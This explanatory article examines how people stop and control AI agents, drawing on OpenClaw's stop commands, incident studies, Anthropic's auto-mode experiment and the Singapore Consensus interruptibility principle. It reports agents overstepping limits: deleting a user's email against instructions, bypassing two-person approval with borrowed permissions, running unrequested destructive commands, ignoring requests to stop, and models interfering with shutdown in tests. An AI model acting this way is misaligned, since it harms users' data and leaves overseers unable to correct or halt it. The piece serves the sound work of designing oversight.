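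OpenClaw could already halt a run without involving the model. The program itself recognised the command "/stop" and, judging by the older tests in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, single words such as "stop", "abort" and "exit". None of Yue's messages matched, including "STOP OPENCLAW", though "stop" on its own would apparently have halted the agent.

Within days, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases it recognises, along with equivalents in several other languages. OpenClaw's help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, now lists all three of Yue's orders. This is an improvement, but the message must still consist only of a listed phrase, so a frightened person may have to guess which wording works. "Stop deleting my email" is not on the list, so the program would pass it to the model as ordinary guidance.

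Ordinary messages now reach the model sooner than they used to. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the program by default delivers them at the next break between actions. Suppose the model has ordered five deletions, one after another, and a message arrives during the second. That deletion finishes, the program skips the other three, and the model reads the message before deciding what to do next. If the model ordered the five to run in parallel, they all go ahead. The manual warns that a request to stop in everyday language "does not confirm that the active turn stopped". A recognised stop command uses a separate route and reports what happened.

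Commands that run in the background are still a problem. The help page tells users to ask the agent to end them, which sends the stop request back through the model.

### Four ways to lose control of an agent

The incident with Yue's inbox is one of 695 that Wang and colleagues collected from two public databases of harm involving AI, one of which Perez also used. They searched the databases, which held 3,754 records in June 2026, by product name, tag and title, and checked 950 candidates against the original news reports. They dropped cases that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure between an agent and the people around it, and sorted the rest into twelve kinds of failure. Two of the researchers coded 139 incidents independently and agreed well on the kinds of failure (Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93).

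The incidents also differ in autonomy, meaning how much each system did by itself. Autonomy was low if a person took part in every step, as in a chat, and high if the system made decisions and acted on them between occasional contacts with a person. 453 incidents had low autonomy and 242 had high autonomy. Four of the twelve kinds of failure concern escape, and an incident can count under more than one kind.

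| Failure | What it means | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| No timely intervention | The problem is visible, but there is no real chance to stop the action before it takes effect | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Failed intervention | Someone tries to stop the agent or hand over to a human, and does not regain control | 25 | 17 | 42 |
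| No effective repair | The people affected cannot undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 | 42 |

The two groups differ most in how much time people had to intervene. Nobody had a real chance to do so in 22 per cent of the high-autonomy incidents, compared with about 1 per cent of the others. A wrong answer in a chat often does no harm until somebody believes it, whereas an agent can act on its own mistake at once. For example, somebody tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records with a request that looked like routine administration. Nobody had to approve the export, and the system logged it only after the data had left. As in the PocketOS deletion, a stop button would have been of little use. The firm needed a limit on what the agent could do, or a delay before its actions took effect.

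Wang and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates. Journalists influence which failures become public, and the more autonomous systems are mostly the newer ones, so autonomy may not be the only cause of the difference. The search also missed incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the same share holds for all 2,775, the collection lacks about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of those it should contain. However, all 23 fit the existing categories.

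Attempts to intervene failed at both levels of autonomy. Users of Replika, a companion chatbot, told it to stop making sexual advances, but it continued or intensified them. An Australian telecommunications company's software kept mistakenly sending technicians to faults while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the software did not recall technicians who were already on the road.

When people regained control, they generally did so from outside the conversation. When an Amazon Alexa speaker in Germany started playing loud music at two in the morning, its owner was away and could not turn it off from his phone. Neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged it. Companies also took blunt measures. Figma, which makes design software, disabled an AI feature completely after it repeatedly copied Apple's weather app. Microsoft limited the length of everyone's conversations with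 its Bing chatbot after it told a journalist to leave his wife.

Wang and colleagues conclude that users need controls between handing over a task completely and shutting the agent down. For example, an email program might let an agent label and archive messages but never delete them. The software has to enforce such a limit, because a prohibition typed into the conversation influences the model's behaviour but doesn't guarantee that it will comply.

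Even an enforced limit can fail if the agent inherits somebody's exemption from it. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro was using an engineer's elevated permissions to fix a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Companies should therefore give an agent its own, narrower permissions instead of those of the person it works for.

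Some people harmed by AI agents had no way to stop them. One agent was exploring a gym's booking system for its user when it removed another member, who had no connection with the agent, from a waiting list. The agent could not put that person back.

### What happened after people intervened

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes in much more detail. They involve three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and come from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. A search found 1,161 possible reports. Yan screened 106 of them and included 28, one of which described three episodes.

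Nobody reported noticing a problem before the agent acted. Nine people noticed during the action, five afterwards but before it had further effects, and sixteen only after damage had occurred. The lack of earlier reports is weak evidence about how alert people are, because Yan included only episodes with real consequences, and a programmer who spots a bad command and refuses it usually has no incident to report.

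In the 22 episodes where people intervened and the outcome is known, they fully contained the problem in six, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight. Nobody tried to intervene in five other episodes, and the outcome is unknown in three.

Yan coded all the episodes alone, with an AI assistant proposing some of the codes, and did not do a planned recheck. The sample also over-represents unusually well-documented complaints. The sample cannot show how often stopping an agent works, but it shows what can happen afterwards.

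A Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing but then, without being asked, ran a command to undo its changes. It did not check whether the command would also destroy unsaved work.

Other stops had no lasting effect. A Codex user halted a stalled step, but the next message restarted it. Another pressed "Continue" after a safety block, and the log shows 15 identical terminations. In another Codex case, one part of the software reported an error although another part had already completed the change. The error message prompted the user to try again, and the second attempt duplicated the work.

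#### Limits that people could not see

Most of the trouble began earlier, with limits that people thought were in force. In 17 episodes a limit existed, but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in the subfolders of a project. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool, but the agent was editing files another way. It corrupted a file, and by the time the user noticed days later, the damage had spread to the backups.

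In five episodes, people relied on a written instruction as though the software enforced it, as Yue did. In another five, they did not know that the agent or one of its tools had a particular capability. In only three episodes did the person understand a limit correctly and the limit still fail. In one of these, Gemini CLI listed 14 rules against dangerous commands as active, but the agent then twice deleted a branch, a separate line of work within a project.

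Yan derives three design requirements from these episodes. One is that interfaces should show what enforces a permission, which actions it covers, how long it lasts and what can switch it off.

The software should also show users which actions finished and which were cancelled by the stop. It should mark retries so that they cannot repeat a change. For a recurring task, it should show how many times the task has run and when it will end. One user limited an hourly task to 17 runs but counted 116 starts.

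Interfaces should show what a recovery restores. After an unexpected shutdown, a Codex user resumed a session and completed the work. Two restarts later, the newer conversation had disappeared and an old checkpoint was back, with a button to continue. The user did not press it, because repeating the old step might have repeated its real effects. Yan wants such a screen to show what will run again, and whether the recovery restores only the conversation or also the files and any outside service.

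Yan presents these as requirements that still need testing. None of them would have stopped Yue's agent, but with the first in place, she could have learned before connecting her real inbox that nothing enforced her instruction to wait. Most people in Yan's sample were experienced developers. If they could not tell an enforced rule from a written request, other users will probably find it harder.

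### Asking first or interrupting later

Yue had to ask her agent to check with her before acting, but some coding agents do this automatically. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Users became less attentive to these prompts, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". They could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little harm, but a sandbox takes work to set up. They could also turn off every prompt, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

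Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

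Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but part of the increase may simply result from approving less. People who have turned off the prompts can no longer refuse a command before it runs, so they have to interrupt instead. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have always differed from those who gave up after ten.

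The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favourable reading, that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the data, since experienced users interrupted 9 per cent of turns, almost double the 5 per cent for less experienced users, but left the other 91 per cent uninterrupted. Many turns are too short to need interrupting, as the median lasted about 45 seconds. But by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, longer than the half hour or so that Bainbridge says a person can watch a machine closely.

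People mostly interrupted agents to improve the work. The most common reason, in 32 per cent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these interruptions may have prevented harm, but the data do not show how many. Anthropic's model Claude sorted the reasons, and the researchers could not check the underlying conversations by hand for privacy reasons.

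Claude Code also paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. These pauses help if the model's uncertainty is a good guide to when it needs help. They would not have helped Yue if the agent no longer had the instruction it was breaking.

#### The planted commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people read approval prompts. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

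The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The check's success rate did not depend on the length of the session.

Combining the testers and the check would hardly have helped. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the check missed, so the other 110 would have got past both.

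Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers are comfortable letting the agent run for hours. It published the comparison to justify a change to the product. It did not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions. That figure matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an owner would be.

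Still, the finding that people miss most dangerous commands is credible, because it reflects badly on prompts that Anthropic itself had used as the default and agrees with older evidence on repeated warnings. In normal use, people approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's prompts, though most of those commands were probably safe. A quarter of interactive sessions already began with the prompts turned off, so the realistic alternative to an automated check in those sessions was no check.

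Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker. The company examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and used a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

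#### What the user still controls

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps, which many people use for things other than programming. In auto mode, a check examines each action and is meant to block any that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.

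In auto mode, users no longer decide on each command, but they can still interrupt the agent or switch back to manual approval. The check that replaces their approval is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Users can get around this limit by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves.

People may be better at judging plans than commands. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual commands. Users probably rejected some plans only because they preferred another approach. But most people can judge a plan to delete 200 emails more easily than the line of code that would do it.

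Under the new arrangement, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. This fits poorly with the experiment, in which testers did worst late in their sessions. The prompts may also return late in a session, after the agent has repeatedly attempted risky actions. A prompt after a long quiet period may get more attention than the fiftieth in a row, but the experiment did not test this.

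Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But even early in a session, the testers refused only about one in six dangerous commands, so a company that follows this advice should give reviewers enough time and explain what each command will do, rather than rely on another approval button.

The check still missed 11 per cent of the planted commands. With manual approval, a person at least sees a harmful command before it runs. When an automated check misses one, the user may notice only once it has taken effect, and then needs a stop that works immediately.

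### Stops outside the agent's reasoning

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) is a report on priorities for AI safety research, with more than 100 contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society. Its companion report on agents lists interruptibility as one of ten principles. Under this principle, people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, and the agent should not be able to tamper with the controls that let them do so.

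The principle requires developers to build these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, the cycle in which the model reads its input, decides what to do and acts. Yue's messages could affect the agent only through that loop. When she ended the process on her computer, the operating system carried out her command whatever the model was doing.

Separation also protects against models that interfere with attempts to shut them down, as some have done in tests. Safe interruptibility would not necessarily prevent such interference. Bengio and colleagues call AI behaviour that undermines control a major challenge for safety testing.

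An agent that can run any command on a computer might be able to switch off the software meant to stop it, even if that software is a separate program. Singapore's technology regulator therefore recommends, in a case study of OpenClaw, running kill switches on a separate layer that the agent cannot alter. Huawei's rules for its HarmonyOS operating system forbid agents from disabling the "back" key or the function that ends a program.

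Bengio and colleagues also want responses in proportion to the problem, from slowing an agent down to shutting it down completely. Applied to Yue's inbox, the steps might look like this:

| Step | What happens | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The mail service accepts only ten deletions a minute | The agent continues, slowly enough for her to react |
| Pause | The agent starts no new actions | It keeps its place and can resume |
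| Isolate | The mail service refuses the agent's requests | The agent can still work on other tasks |
| Terminate | The computer ends the process | She has to start the task again |

The limit of ten deletions a minute would have kept the losses to about 30 emails in the three minutes after her first question. It would also have applied if she had been asleep, but the agent could still have deleted thousands of emails by morning.

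People are more willing to intervene when they can do something milder than terminating the agent. Someone who has left an agent working for three hours may hesitate to terminate it, for the reason Herrmann gives in discussing costly emergency stops. Pausing the agent lets them check a suspicion without losing the work.

Stopping an agent safely "at any point" is hard. If an agent is moving files to a new disk, stopping it halfway may leave some files on each disk and one incomplete. OpenClaw holds the user's message when a running tool cannot safely stop. Waiting is sensible for a file transfer but dangerous for a mass deletion, so developers have to decide for each tool whether to finish the current step or abandon it.

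A stop also has to reach everything the agent has started. OpenClaw's background commands can keep running after the user interrupts the agent's wait for them, and a scheduler may start the agent again later. Bengio and colleagues leave part of this problem to future research, including how to end a retired agent's background tasks and any agents it has created.

Under the principle, developers build the controls, the organisations that use an agent decide what should trigger them, and whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for reversing its effects where necessary. This division suits a company with an IT department better than someone with an agent on a home computer, who may be all three parties at once. European law requires a stop function only for high-risk systems, and a personal email assistant would not normally be one.

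The evidence for the principle is mostly expert agreement, supported by examples from companies' own policies and product descriptions. Those documents show that developers accept the idea, but few include measurements of whether a user can stop an agent in time. A useful test would give people an agent that starts deleting the wrong files, then record how long they take to stop it and how many files they lose.

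Mail providers could meet much of the requirement without waiting for agent developers, by adding a button to their apps that cuts off an agent's access to the mailbox. Yue could have pressed it on her phone, and it would have worked even if OpenClaw wasn't reading her messages.
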